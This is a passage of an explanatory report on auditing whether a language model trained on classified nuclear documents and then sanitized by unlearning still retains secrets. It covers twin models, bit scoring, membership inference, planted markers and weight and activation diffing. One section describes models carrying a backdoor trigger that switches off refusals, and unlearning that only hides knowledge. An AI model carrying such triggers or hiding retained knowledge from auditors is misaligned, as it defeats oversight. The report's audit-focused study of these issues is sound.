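To check that the facts were independent, they also invented people with random years of birth. They taught four groups of these facts to a model that had never trained on any of them, then tested it on the fifth group. Its best score over several attempts was 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Reporting only the best attempt probably explains part of the difference.

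The invented birthdays gave a different result when Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by further training and then applied unlearning. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original score. They suspect that further training changes a model more superficially than original training does, so its effects are easier to reverse. If a weapons laboratory continues training a public model on its own documents, some of the classified knowledge may therefore be easier to remove. However, they tried only one such set of facts, and a laboratory would presumably train for much longer on much more varied text.

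To use the method on the warehouse model, a reviewer could take the code names of 100 secret projects, train copies of the sanitized model and the twin on 80 of them, and test both copies on the other 20. If the chain names its projects after rivers, the twin will learn this from the 80 and guess river names. The twin's improvement shows how much the facts reveal about each other, and only a larger improvement in the sanitized model counts as residue. The twin's copy has trained on secrets, so the reviewer has to treat it as classified and can't use it as a baseline again.

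Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method can't test a skill, such as programming, because a skill doesn't divide into independent facts. They add that it could miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a separate place in the model.

They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. The process has fully removed the answer if

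I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the answer had been different, the treated weights would not be predictably different. They intend this only for questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

### Measuring a preference in bits

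The hardest residual knowledge to find is a preference among public claims. For example, newspapers may have named four towns as equally likely sites, and the secret memos may have left a model with only a preference for one of them, Harwick. A search of the model's answers will find only published claims.

A reviewer who knows the right answer can measure the preference from the probability p that the model gives it. The uncertainty that remains is −log₂ p bits, which comes to 2 bits for an even guess among four towns. If the model puts 85% on Harwick, about 0.23 bits remain, so it has gained about 1.77 bits over an even guess. The twin may also have gained something, by noticing the motorways and the job advertisements, and the reviewer has to subtract that gain:

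| Model | Probability on Harwick | Bits left | Gain over an even guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even guess | 25% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Twin | 40% | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Sanitized model | 85% | 0.23 | 1.77 |

The last two rows differ by 1.09 bits, which is the part of the preference that public text does not seem to explain.

This score overstates how much a user who doesn't know the answer learns. If the sanitized model gives each of the other three towns 5%, a user who believes its probabilities gains about 1.15 bits and still has about 0.85 bits of uncertainty.

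Scoring in bits can separate two models even when both name the wrong town. Suppose the correct town is Harwick, but most newspapers favour another town and both models give that one 45%. The sanitized model gives Harwick 30%, while the twin gives it 15%. Marking only the top answer would score both models zero, but scoring in bits puts the sanitized model one bit ahead.

Small differences can add up over many questions. If the sanitized model scores 0.1 bits higher than the twin on each of 50 unrelated questions, the total is 5 bits, so it gave the complete answer key 2⁵, or 32, times the probability that the twin gave it. Luck in training might produce a difference that large between two twins, so the reviewer still needs several twins. One confident mistake can also distort the total. A model that gives a right answer a probability of 0.1% scores about 8 bits below an even guess on that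 question, which more than cancels the 5 bits, so the reviewer should also check each question separately.

A very low score can be a sign of residue. Unlearning often works by pushing a model away from the right answer, and it may push too far. If the sanitized model gives Harwick 1% and the other three towns 33% each, it scores 4.64 bits below an even guess. A user who noticed that the model almost never mentions one of the four rumoured towns could guess why. By Deeb and Roger's definition the secret is still there, because the model would have avoided a different town if the answer had been different. A large difference from the twins in either direction should therefore count against the model.

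Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give no marks for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Grading the probabilities a model assigns to text avoids this problem. It also gets around refusals, because a model assigns a probability to any text, even text it would refuse to write.

These probabilities are not always reliable. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that its confidence matched its accuracy better before the later training that turned it into a chat assistant. The twins need the same later training as the sanitized model, or the reviewer may mistake a change in confidence for a change in knowledge.

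### What a grader may not say

Only people with access to the secrets can grade answers about them, and the answer key is classified. If the questions come from published claims, the key lists which claims are true, and that list may be more sensitive than any of the claims.

The Department of Energy has long told its cleared staff not to comment on classified information that turns up in public. Its *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person "locate the information or confirm the classified nature or technical accuracy of the information". Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations still forbids cleared people to confirm or expand on the status or accuracy of such information, including information they only suspect is Restricted Data.

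A grader could break the rule without quoting a secret. Training slides from the Department of Energy (2014) treat saying whether a published design will work as a comment on its accuracy. In one of their examples, an official is asked where nuclear weapons are. He says no for countries x and y but "no comment" for country z, which reveals that there are weapons in country z.

The choice of questions can also amount to a comment on published claims. Cleared staff may collect public articles on a sensitive subject, but they may not collect only those that contain classified information, because the collection would show which ones do. Similarly, a list of test questions drawn only from true published claims would confirm them all. The test also needs false claims and harmless ones, and somebody without access to the answers should choose them by a fixed rule, so that an outsider who obtained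 the list could learn nothing from it.

Part 1045 is a convenient guide for the harmless questions because it lists subjects that officials generally presume to be unclassified, including mathematics, basic physics and chemistry, and most information on civilian power reactors. The presumption has exceptions, so a classification officer would still have to check the questions.

### What scores and refusals can give away

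Suppose a company without clearances submits its model to a government laboratory for testing, and the laboratory sends back only a score. The answer key to 100 four-option questions contains up to 200 bits. On average, a score out of 100 reveals at most log₂ 101 (about 6.7) bits, and a pass-or-fail result reveals at most 1 bit. A single score is therefore usually safe, but a perfect score would reveal the whole key to anyone who had seen the model's answers.

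Repeated scores are much less safe. A company that controls its model's answers could change one of them and submit the model again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more submission shows which of the other two options is correct. The company could recover the full key in at most 200 further submissions. The laboratory can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores and changing the questions.

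Release decisions can give the same kind of signal. If officials approve four versions of a model and block the fifth, anyone with access to all five can look for what the fifth does differently. If a developer publishes a list of the topics it deleted, readers learn which public rumours deserve attention. A filter that lets a model discuss three of the rumoured towns but not Harwick gives the same kind of signal as the official's response about country z.

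The bulletin's suggested remedy is to answer every question on a sensitive subject with "We do not comment on this type of information," whether or not the true answer is secret. A model could do the same by refusing to discuss any possible site for the warehouse, but it would then also refuse to repeat what was in the newspaper. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a requested document exists when its existence is itself classified. If an agency gave this answer only when the document did exist, the answer would soon reveal the document's existence.

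It is particularly awkward for officials to tell a company that its public-only model has worked out a secret, because the company can't fix the problem without knowing which answer is sensitive, and pointing to the answer confirms it. Judge Warren had much the same effect on Howard Morland's article when he told the public in Finding 15 that it was more accurate than anything already in print.

### Why the model's guesses carry weight

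Even if a sanitized model retains nothing, people who know about its classified training may trust its answers more than another model's. Suppose a user thinks four towns are equally likely and asks an ordinary public model, which he knows is right 40% of the time on such questions. Its answer is "Harwick", so he now gives Harwick a 40% chance. Then he asks the sanitized model, which gives the same answer. He thinks there is an even chance that it retains the memos, in which case it would be right 95% of the time, and that otherwise it is no better than the public model. Going by the sanitized model alone, he should give Harwick a chance of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40%, or 67.5%.

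The extra 27.5 points come from the model's reputation. Officials seem to have had a similar worry in 1950, when they cut statements from Hans Bethe's article even though others had already published them. If the sanitized model holds no memos, its reputation misleads the user, and an adversary who trusted it might waste effort on the wrong town. But a laboratory can hardly rely on such mistakes, because the model will often be right.

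One solution is to publish the comparison with the twins. A statement that the sanitized model did no better than models trained only on public text would bring the user back to 40%. But if the laboratory published only good results, its silence about another model would suggest that the model had failed. The laboratory would have to decide before testing whether to publish every result or none.

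The model's reputation may also matter to officials. Under part 1045, a leak does not automatically declassify anything, but officials must consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". That standard predates models of this kind, and it isn't obvious whether a confident answer from a model that was once trained on weapons data would meet it.

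### NNSA's tests with AI developers

The nearest existing practice is NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA experts began probing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information in April 2024, and the pilot later extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings. The same report says President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

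In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). According to Anthropic, after a year of testing NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Because NNSA could not share its secrets or Anthropic its users' conversations, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier. NNSA then checked whether the results matched the intended labels.

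The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, with 96.2% overall accuracy. Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Most real conversations are harmless, so the test was a relatively weak measure of false alarms. Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news, which Anthropic identified as harmless by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together.

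This work is most useful to a reviewer as an example of how a cleared agency can help an uncleared company without giving it the answers. The classifier classifies conversations by topic, but it can't be used to determine whether Claude's answer is correct, let alone where Claude learned it.

NNSA's undisclosed results may be more valuable. If Anthropic trained Claude without classified data, they show how a strong model trained only on public data handles questions written by people who know the answers. A laboratory could put the same questions to its sanitized model and compare the results, though another developer's model would be only a rough baseline. The work may not have continued. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology.

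Developers' published safety reports, known as system cards, contain little information about nuclear testing. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 list a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on their contents pages. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, mentions tests on chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and the corresponding heading in the July card for Opus 5 is "On chemical and biological risks". The change in headings does not show that nuclear testing stopped, particularly since the detailed findings had been secret from the start. Amazon (2025) reported that a contractor, Nemesys Insights, had tested Amazon's Nova models on how people outside government might obtain or use illicit radioactive material. A tester can study much of this security question without weapons secrets.

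The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in its *Research Update* (2026) that experts at its workshops said nuclear risks were hard to assess without access to highly classified information. The forum therefore turned to the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials, and it hopes to develop shared tests that use no classified information. Such tests could help a reviewer match the general ability of a sanitized model and its twin, but they could not show whether the sanitized model retains a secret, because nobody writing them would know it.

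In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards.

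## Looking for traces of the classified documents themselves

A reviewer who has the weights and the classified files can compare answers and also look for signs that the model trained on those particular documents. A public-only twin might infer that the supermarket chain will build in Harwick, but a secret memo should be no more familiar to it than a similar memo that was never used for training.

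Researchers normally use such methods to find out whether a model trained on a text. The reviewer of a sanitized model already knows that it did, and wants to learn whether sanitizing removed the traces. The reviewer should therefore also run each test on the model as it was before sanitizing, if the developer kept that version. If a test detects nothing in that version, a negative result after sanitizing is little evidence that the traces were removed.

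### Testing for a single document

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied membership inference by a tester who can only query the model. The usual clue is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the document's words. Models tend to predict a text better after training on it. But some texts are easy for any model, so a low loss means little by itself. Stronger tests compare how likely the observed loss ℓ is under each explanation:

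likelihood ratio = P(ℓ, if the model trained on the document) ÷ P(ℓ, if it did not).

To estimate the two probabilities, a researcher trains many reference models, some with the document and some without it, much as for counterfactual memorization. Suppose the losses on a memo average 2.0 for models that trained on it and 2.4 for models that did not, and the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. Flagging every model with a loss of 2.0 or less catches half of those that trained on the memo (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags about 2.3% of those that did not (the false-positive rate). A stricter cut-off lowers both rates.

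Researchers often summarize a test's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### The record on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests of whether a model had trained on a given text. They used public models of up to 12 billion weights whose training texts they knew exactly. Outside computer code, no test reached an AUC above 0.6. They gave two reasons. First, a large model usually trains on each document only about once among billions of words, so one document has little effect on it. Second, unseen text overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia samples also occurred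 in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the unseen code samples.

Earlier studies had reported better results, and their choice of unseen text may explain much of the difference. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles written after the training data ended, the AUC of one test on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The test was largely detecting new subjects and vocabulary. A nuclear reviewer would make the same mistake by comparing classified reports with journal articles. The reports have their own layout, markings and jargon, so even a model trained on neither would probably predict the two with different accuracy. A fair test would compare the reports with classified reports of the same kind and period that the developer kept out of training.

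Weak tests might have caused these weak results, since none of the five involved training models with and without each document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion weights. With the usual single pass over the usual amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was 0.699 for a model of 85 million weights but 0.553 for the largest.

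Texts were easier to detect when they were repeated or came late in training. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. A laboratory that trains a public model further with several passes over a modest classified collection would create both conditions, so its documents may be more detectable than these averages suggest, at least before sanitizing.

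Hayes and colleagues also examined whether anyone could extract the detected texts from the model. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None could be extracted in practice, as even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model trained on the document, but not that a user could obtain its contents.

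More recent results are broadly similar. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) introduced a benchmark that covers every stage of training and matches seen and unseen texts more carefully than earlier benchmarks did. The best existing test reached an AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than anything else.

Rewording is a problem for a reviewer who cares about content, because a test on a memo's exact wording can find a trace that a test on a close paraphrase misses, even though both contain the same secret. Duan and colleagues set a cut-off at which a test wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts, then replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with tokens of similar meaning. The two tests they tried flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the reworded texts, compared with 10% of the unseen ones.

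Membership tests can also produce false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flagged unseen examples that closely resembled training examples. They concluded that such tests can identify a memorized group but not reliably the exact member of it. If officials have published a redacted version of a classified report, a test may therefore flag the full report because the model trained on the public one.

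### The missing false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, made a more basic objection, with copyright lawsuits in mind. To prove that a company's model trained on a novel, the novelist must show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not. In symbols, the false-positive rate for a text x is

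P(the test flags x, for a model f trained without x),

where the probability covers the luck of training. Estimating it takes many models, built like the one in dispute but without the novel. An outsider doesn't know the company's data or methods and couldn't afford the training if he did.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, most often the share of other unseen texts that the test flags in the one model they have. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted here to memos. Suppose that, by some accident of training, half of all models that never saw a certain memo predict it very well, while every such model predicts all other unseen memos badly. A test that flags well-predicted memos then has an actual false-positive rate of 50% for this memo. A researcher who has one model and a thousand other unseen memos will find no false alarms and report a rate of zero.

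Another substitute compares the real text with versions the writer could just as easily have published. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because their publication filled the web with reviews and fan pages that use the name. A secret memo should have far less effect on public text, which helps the reviewer, but other memos in the classified files may quote it.

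Zhang, Das and colleagues accept membership tests as sound when the tester controls the data and can train models with and without it. The weapons laboratory can meet those conditions if it is willing to pay for the training, so it would still have to build twins for a membership test, and it may need more of them. Suppose the sanitized model gives a memo a higher familiarity score than any of five twins do. If no trace of the memo remained, each of the six models would be equally likely to give the highest score, so this result would occur by chance one time in six. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 twins, unless the laboratory is prepared to assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

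### Testing a whole collection

Signs that a model was trained on particular texts may be too weak to detect in one document but clear across a thousand. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whole collections. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities would decide whether, say, a writer's manuscripts were in the training data. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued that membership tests do work on language models, but only on several documents at once.

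If a test has an AUC of 0.68 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width, training documents score on average 0.66 standard deviations above unseen ones. This gap is too small to tell reliably whether a single document was in the training set. But if the reviewer compares 100 classified reports from the training set with 100 that the developer held back, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ 100), or about 0.14. The gap is then 4.7 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

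This assumes that the documents' scores vary independently, and they may not. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scores depend on each other when a researcher computes them all with one fitted rule and calibrates them against one set of unseen documents. If those unseen documents are unusual, every comparison is off in the same direction. Scores also depend on each other when the reports quote one another.

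A bigger difficulty for a sanitized model is that an average can hide a small residue. If the treatment worked on 95 of the 100 reports but left the full signal in five, the average gap would shrink to 0.033 standard deviations, less than a quarter of a standard error, and the collection would look clean. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) excludes cases in which a model trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples, on the grounds that dataset inference is the wrong tool for them. That may be reasonable in a dispute about data theft, where using a tenth of a collection is a minor offence, but five surviving weapons reports would be a serious failure.

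The 2026 framework therefore searches for suspicious subsets as well as testing single documents and whole collections. According to the framework, existing methods mostly give one verdict for the whole collection. A reviewer could also divide the files by subject before testing, so that residue confined to one subject stands out.

The laboratory has an advantage over most auditors because a cleared reviewer knows which files the unsanitized model trained on. He can calibrate a test on that model before using it on the sanitized one. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of tables rather than language models, separates external auditors, who have only data that the model certainly did not train on, from internal auditors, who also have data that it did. The reviewer would be an internal auditor.

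### Planted markers

A developer can make the false-positive rate easy to calculate by inserting a randomly drawn string in the classified files before training. Because the draw is random and nothing else depends on it, a model with no trace of the files is no more likely to give a high probability to that string than to any other that could have been drawn.

Suppose the developer of the warehouse model adds a random nine-digit filing number to a memo. After sanitizing, the reviewer gives the model the start of the memo and measures how probable it finds each of the billion possible numbers, or a large random sample of them. He then sees where the real one ranks. Zhang, Das and colleagues show that, if the model did not train on the marker, the chance that it lands in the top k of N possibilities is at most

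k ÷ N.

A number drawn at random from a billion has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the model's top 1,000 if the model was never trained on it. The reviewer needs no reference models, and any odd preferences this model has among numbers don't matter, because the probability comes from the random draw and not from the training.

Sanitizing may leave only a slight preference, so it is better to plant several markers. Suppose the developer plants 20 in different memos, and three of them rank in the top 1% of possible numbers. The expected number by luck is 0.2, and the chance of three or more is

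1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) − (190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001.

Three faint traces, none convincing alone, would appear together by chance only one time in a thousand. The reviewer has to choose the 1% cut-off before looking at the results. If he also counts numbers that the model ranks suspiciously low, which overdone unlearning could cause, he has to include that in the calculation.

The marker can also be an invented fact. The developer might draw a fictitious supplier's name from a list of 1,000 equally plausible ones and write a few memos about that supplier. The same formula applies, with N = 1,000. An invented fact behaves more like real content than a number does, because the model can learn it in one wording and repeat it in another. However, the model's legitimate users may believe the supplier is real, so somebody has to keep a list of the invented facts.

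Two variations mark more of the text. A developer can use software to slightly favour certain words throughout the classified documents, and Zhang, Das and colleagues report that researchers can detect this preference in a model when as little as 5% of its training text was marked. *DebugLM* (2026) explicitly trains a model to link its behaviour to a tag for the dataset responsible. Further training could weaken the tags, so they would have to be tested again after sanitizing.

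The people who sanitize the model must not know the markers, or they could pass the test by removing only those 20 numbers. Even if they don't know them, missing markers, like wrong answers about code names, do not show that the substance of the files is gone. The model may never have learned a number that appears in one memo, but it is more likely to have learned a technical result that recurs across the files and fits with science it knows from public text. Planting some markers as often as a typical result recurs would make the test fairer, but they would still be arbitrary facts without that connection to public science.

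If a model reproduces a long passage of a classified document word for word, this is evidence that it was trained on the document, much as reproducing a deliberately planted marker would be. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of passages that could plausibly have followed them. For a few sentences of ordinary prose, the number of plausible passages is enormous, so the chance is very small. The reviewer still has to check that the passage isn't boilerplate or a quotation from something public.

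A reviewer can make this search stricter than an outsider could by prompting the model with the real opening of each document. Finding no match is still inconclusive. Satvaty and colleagues note that a limited number of attempts may miss memorized text, and cite a finding that counting near-copies as well as exact ones can double the amount detected. Their survey also gives the example of a model that puts a person's real phone number into a sentence that never appeared in its training data, which a search for matching sentences would miss.

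### Which document lies behind an answer

If the model says "Harwick", a reviewer may want to know whether that came from the newspaper or the memos. Retraining without each document in turn would give some indication, at the price of one training run per document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed for much smaller models, estimate the effect from the finished weights. For a document d and an answer a, the estimated rise in the model's error on a if d had been missing is proportional to

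g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d).

Here g(d) is the gradient for the document, a list of how much the model's error on it would change with a small change in each weight, and g(a) is the same list for the answer. The result is positive if the weight changes that help the model predict the memo also help it answer "Harwick". H describes how sharply each weight change would raise the model's error on the rest of the training data. A document has more influence through changes that raise that error only slightly.

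The formula takes a lot of computation because H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so using the method at this scale requires heavily approximating H. The method also needs a gradient for each document, which takes roughly as much computation as training on that document once. Scanning the classified files and a selection of public documents is feasible, but scanning all the public text would take about as much computation as another pass of training.

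The estimate's reliability is harder to judge, because the theory assumes that training has settled at the point of least error and that removing a document would move the weights only slightly. Developers usually stop training a large language model well before that point. Sanitizing the model then moves the weights again, so the estimate describes a model that the original training did not directly produce.

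Other attribution methods rank documents by how well they support an answer. *DataDignity* (2026) warns that a high-ranked document is evidence of support within the collection searched, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". The newspaper and the memo both name Harwick, so both would rank highly whichever one the model learned from.

Files held back from training provide a check on either kind of method. If they score as high as the memos the model trained on, the scores are measuring resemblance rather than the effect of training. Low scores for every memo don't show that the model learned nothing from them, because the influence of a repeated fact is divided among the memos that contain it.

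### Comparing the model before and after

A laboratory that starts from a public model can subtract that model from the trained one and study the difference. This doesn't require knowing what the training data contained, so it might reveal a residue that nobody thought to ask about.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, before and after further training on a narrow subject. They gave both versions 10,000 web texts unrelated to that subject and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it was writing to see how the text changed. For a model further trained on documents containing false facts about baking,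 the top word was "Culinary".

They repeated this for 33 models built on seven base models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Another AI system, acting as investigator, had to say what each model had trained on:

| Information given to the investigator | Broad subject right | Most details right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
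| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions behind these striking numbers favoured the method. The trace seems to arise because every training document shared one theme. Mixing in ordinary web text equal to a tenth of the training documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade was no better than the grade for naming the broad subject. Yet two of the three models in that experiment retained the false facts almost as firmly as before, even though the trace had faded. Training a model for general conversation left little or no trace.

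A classified collection that covers many subjects and is mixed with public papers would probably leave a faint trace. The reviewer might learn from it only that the new model had trained on nuclear subjects, which he already knew. A twin trained on public nuclear papers would show the same. Only a specific detail missing from the twins' traces would be evidence of classified training data.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead compared a model's weights before and after further training. They took the difference in each part of the model and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split it into separate directions ordered by size. The largest directions tend to correspond to what the further training taught. The researchers then watched for prompts that pushed the model's activations unusually far along any of the top 20 directions in each part.

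They first tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches off the model's refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attributed to trigger words that were also common in ordinary conversation. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

Their test on three models that developers had treated to forget a subject is closer to a reviewer's case. The method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of responses to questions on the forgotten subject, with false alarms below 2%. So unlearning can leave a mark, which shows that somebody treated the subject but does not by itself show that the knowledge remains. In some models, though, interfering with the marked directions brought back part of the forgotten knowledge, which suggests that the treatment had hidden it. The mark is also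 a security problem. If the laboratory began with a model that anyone can download and then released the sanitized weights, outsiders could do the same subtraction and learn which subjects it had tried to remove.

Finding no such direction is weak evidence that a subject was absent from the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan searched three widely used models for unexpected training subjects by running a million conversations through them. For one model, OLMo, they could check the results against samples of its published training data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the samples and produced three directions, while political content made up 1.7–3.7% and produced none. The search can also find only subjects that come up in the conversations, so a reviewer would have to run conversations on sensitive subjects through the model on a classified machine.

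### What each method needs and shows

| Method | Access required | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership test on one document | The document, the model's probabilities and many models trained without the document | The model probably trained on this text or a close neighbour; it may still be unable to reproduce it | Very little, since these tests are weak on large models and miss rewording |
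| Dataset inference | Many classified files, comparable files held back from training and the model's probabilities | Some of the collection still affects the model | No widespread trace of the wording; a few files may survive |
| Planted markers | Random markers inserted before training and the model's probabilities | Classified training still affects the model, with a known chance of error | The markers are gone or were never learned; the substance may remain |
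| Verbatim reproduction | The files and many queries | The model holds the passage, if it is long and was never public | Little, because other prompts might work and the content may survive in other words |
| Influence functions | The weights, the documents and heavy computation | The document could have supported the answer | Little, because similar documents share the credit |
| Comparison of activations | The model before classified training and after sanitizing | The broad subject of later training, sometimes details | Little if the training was broad or mixed with other text |
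| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights and conversations that touch the subject | Later training or unlearning changed how the model handles the subject | Little, since some training subjects leave no distinct direction |

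## What each finding would mean for release

Testing a sanitized model gives a reviewer two findings that bear on its release. The first is whether the model shows a trace of its classified training, such as a planted marker, an unpublished code name or unusual familiarity with the files. The second is whether a twin trained only on public data does as well on the sensitive questions. These findings can occur in any combination, so there are four possible outcomes.

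| Trace found? | Twin does as well? | Likely explanation | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Classified training still improves the answers | Keeping the model classified |
| Yes | Yes | Some residue remains, but public text is enough for the tested answers | Keeping the model classified while officials decide whether the residue matters |
| No | No | Residue that the trace tests missed, or a weak twin | Holding the model back until further tests explain the gap |
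| No | Yes | The competence is publicly derivable | Release, provided the derivable answers are not themselves secret |

### The four outcomes

The decision is easiest when the reviewer finds a trace and the twin does worse. The two findings could have different causes. The trace might be a useless code name, and the model's better answers might come from public physics that it learned from classified reports. But there is no good case for release until somebody shows this. The developer can sanitize the model again, but the reviewer will then need new questions and markers, because a developer who knows which tests the model failed can train it to pass them.

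A trace in a model that does no better than its twin is harder to judge. Suppose the warehouse model produces the project's secret code name, but the twin picks Harwick as often and as confidently. Public text is enough to name the town, so withholding the model seems to protect only the code name. However, the trace shows that the sanitizing failed at least once, and the twin is known to match the model only on the questions the reviewer asked, so the model may also have kept a fact that nobody tested.

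If the twin does worse and no trace turns up, the gap is the main evidence. Trace tests can easily miss a technical result that the model learned from many reports. A failed training run or too few attempts could also explain the twin's lower score, and the reviewer can check for both. Until the reviewer has done so, it seems right to treat the gap as residue, because the developer is better placed to explain it.

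The best outcome for the developer is that the twin scores equally and the trace tests find nothing, but even this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reviewer starts at even odds that residue remains, and the trace tests detect residue 60% of the time and have a 1% false alarm rate, a clean trace result lowers the probability of residue only to 29%. The twin's equal score should lower it further, but only for knowledge that would have improved the tested answers. The equal score also doesn't show whether the answers both models give are Restricted Data.

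### How information leaves the Restricted Data category

Restricted Data remains Restricted Data even if a model can derive it from public text. The category depends on content, and under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, information leaves it only when officials decide to remove it. The Energy Department must from time to time determine which data "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security" and declassify them. If the data relate primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons, the Energy and Defense departments decide together, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also remove such data from the category but keep them classified, if they agree that the rules for ordinary defense information will protect them well enough.

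Officials can consider public derivability as evidence when deciding whether to declassify a fact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the others are categories derived from it), they weigh the same criteria when declassifying old information as when classifying new information. Those criteria include possible harm and whether the information is readily apparent to knowledgeable observers. An official could therefore accept that a good model can derive a fact and still refuse to declassify it, because a clear official statement would save an adversary months of checking.

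A twin that gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts may not show that a fact is readily apparent, because that answer is hard to recognise among the wrong ones. Getting it right every time would be much better evidence.

Anyone may submit a written proposal to declassify information, so a laboratory could use the twin's results to support one. But declassification would confirm the fact to everyone, and officials might prefer to keep both the fact and the model secret. Declassified information also can't always circulate freely, because another provision of the U.S. Code covers the unauthorized dissemination of unclassified information on weapon design that came from declassified Restricted Data.

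Declassifying one fact would also not clear the whole model, because a single remaining secret could keep all of its weights classified. An official can black out a classified paragraph and release the rest of a report, but nobody can reliably remove classified knowledge from a model's weights.

### When origin matters

The legal status of national security information can depend on its source. If a private company's twin works out a military plan from newspapers, its answer normally falls outside the Obama administration's executive order. But if a sanitized model gives the same answer because it retains the plan, its output reproduces classified information. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarizes such information must carry forward the original markings without waiting for a new classification decision.

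The reviewer's finding on residue therefore matters more in law for a battlefield plan, where it can determine whether the answer is classified, than for a weapon design, where it shows only how the answer got into the model.

The difference is smaller when a weapons laboratory builds the twin, because officials could probably classify that twin's output too. Under the order, a contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

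### Whether the model itself could be Restricted Data

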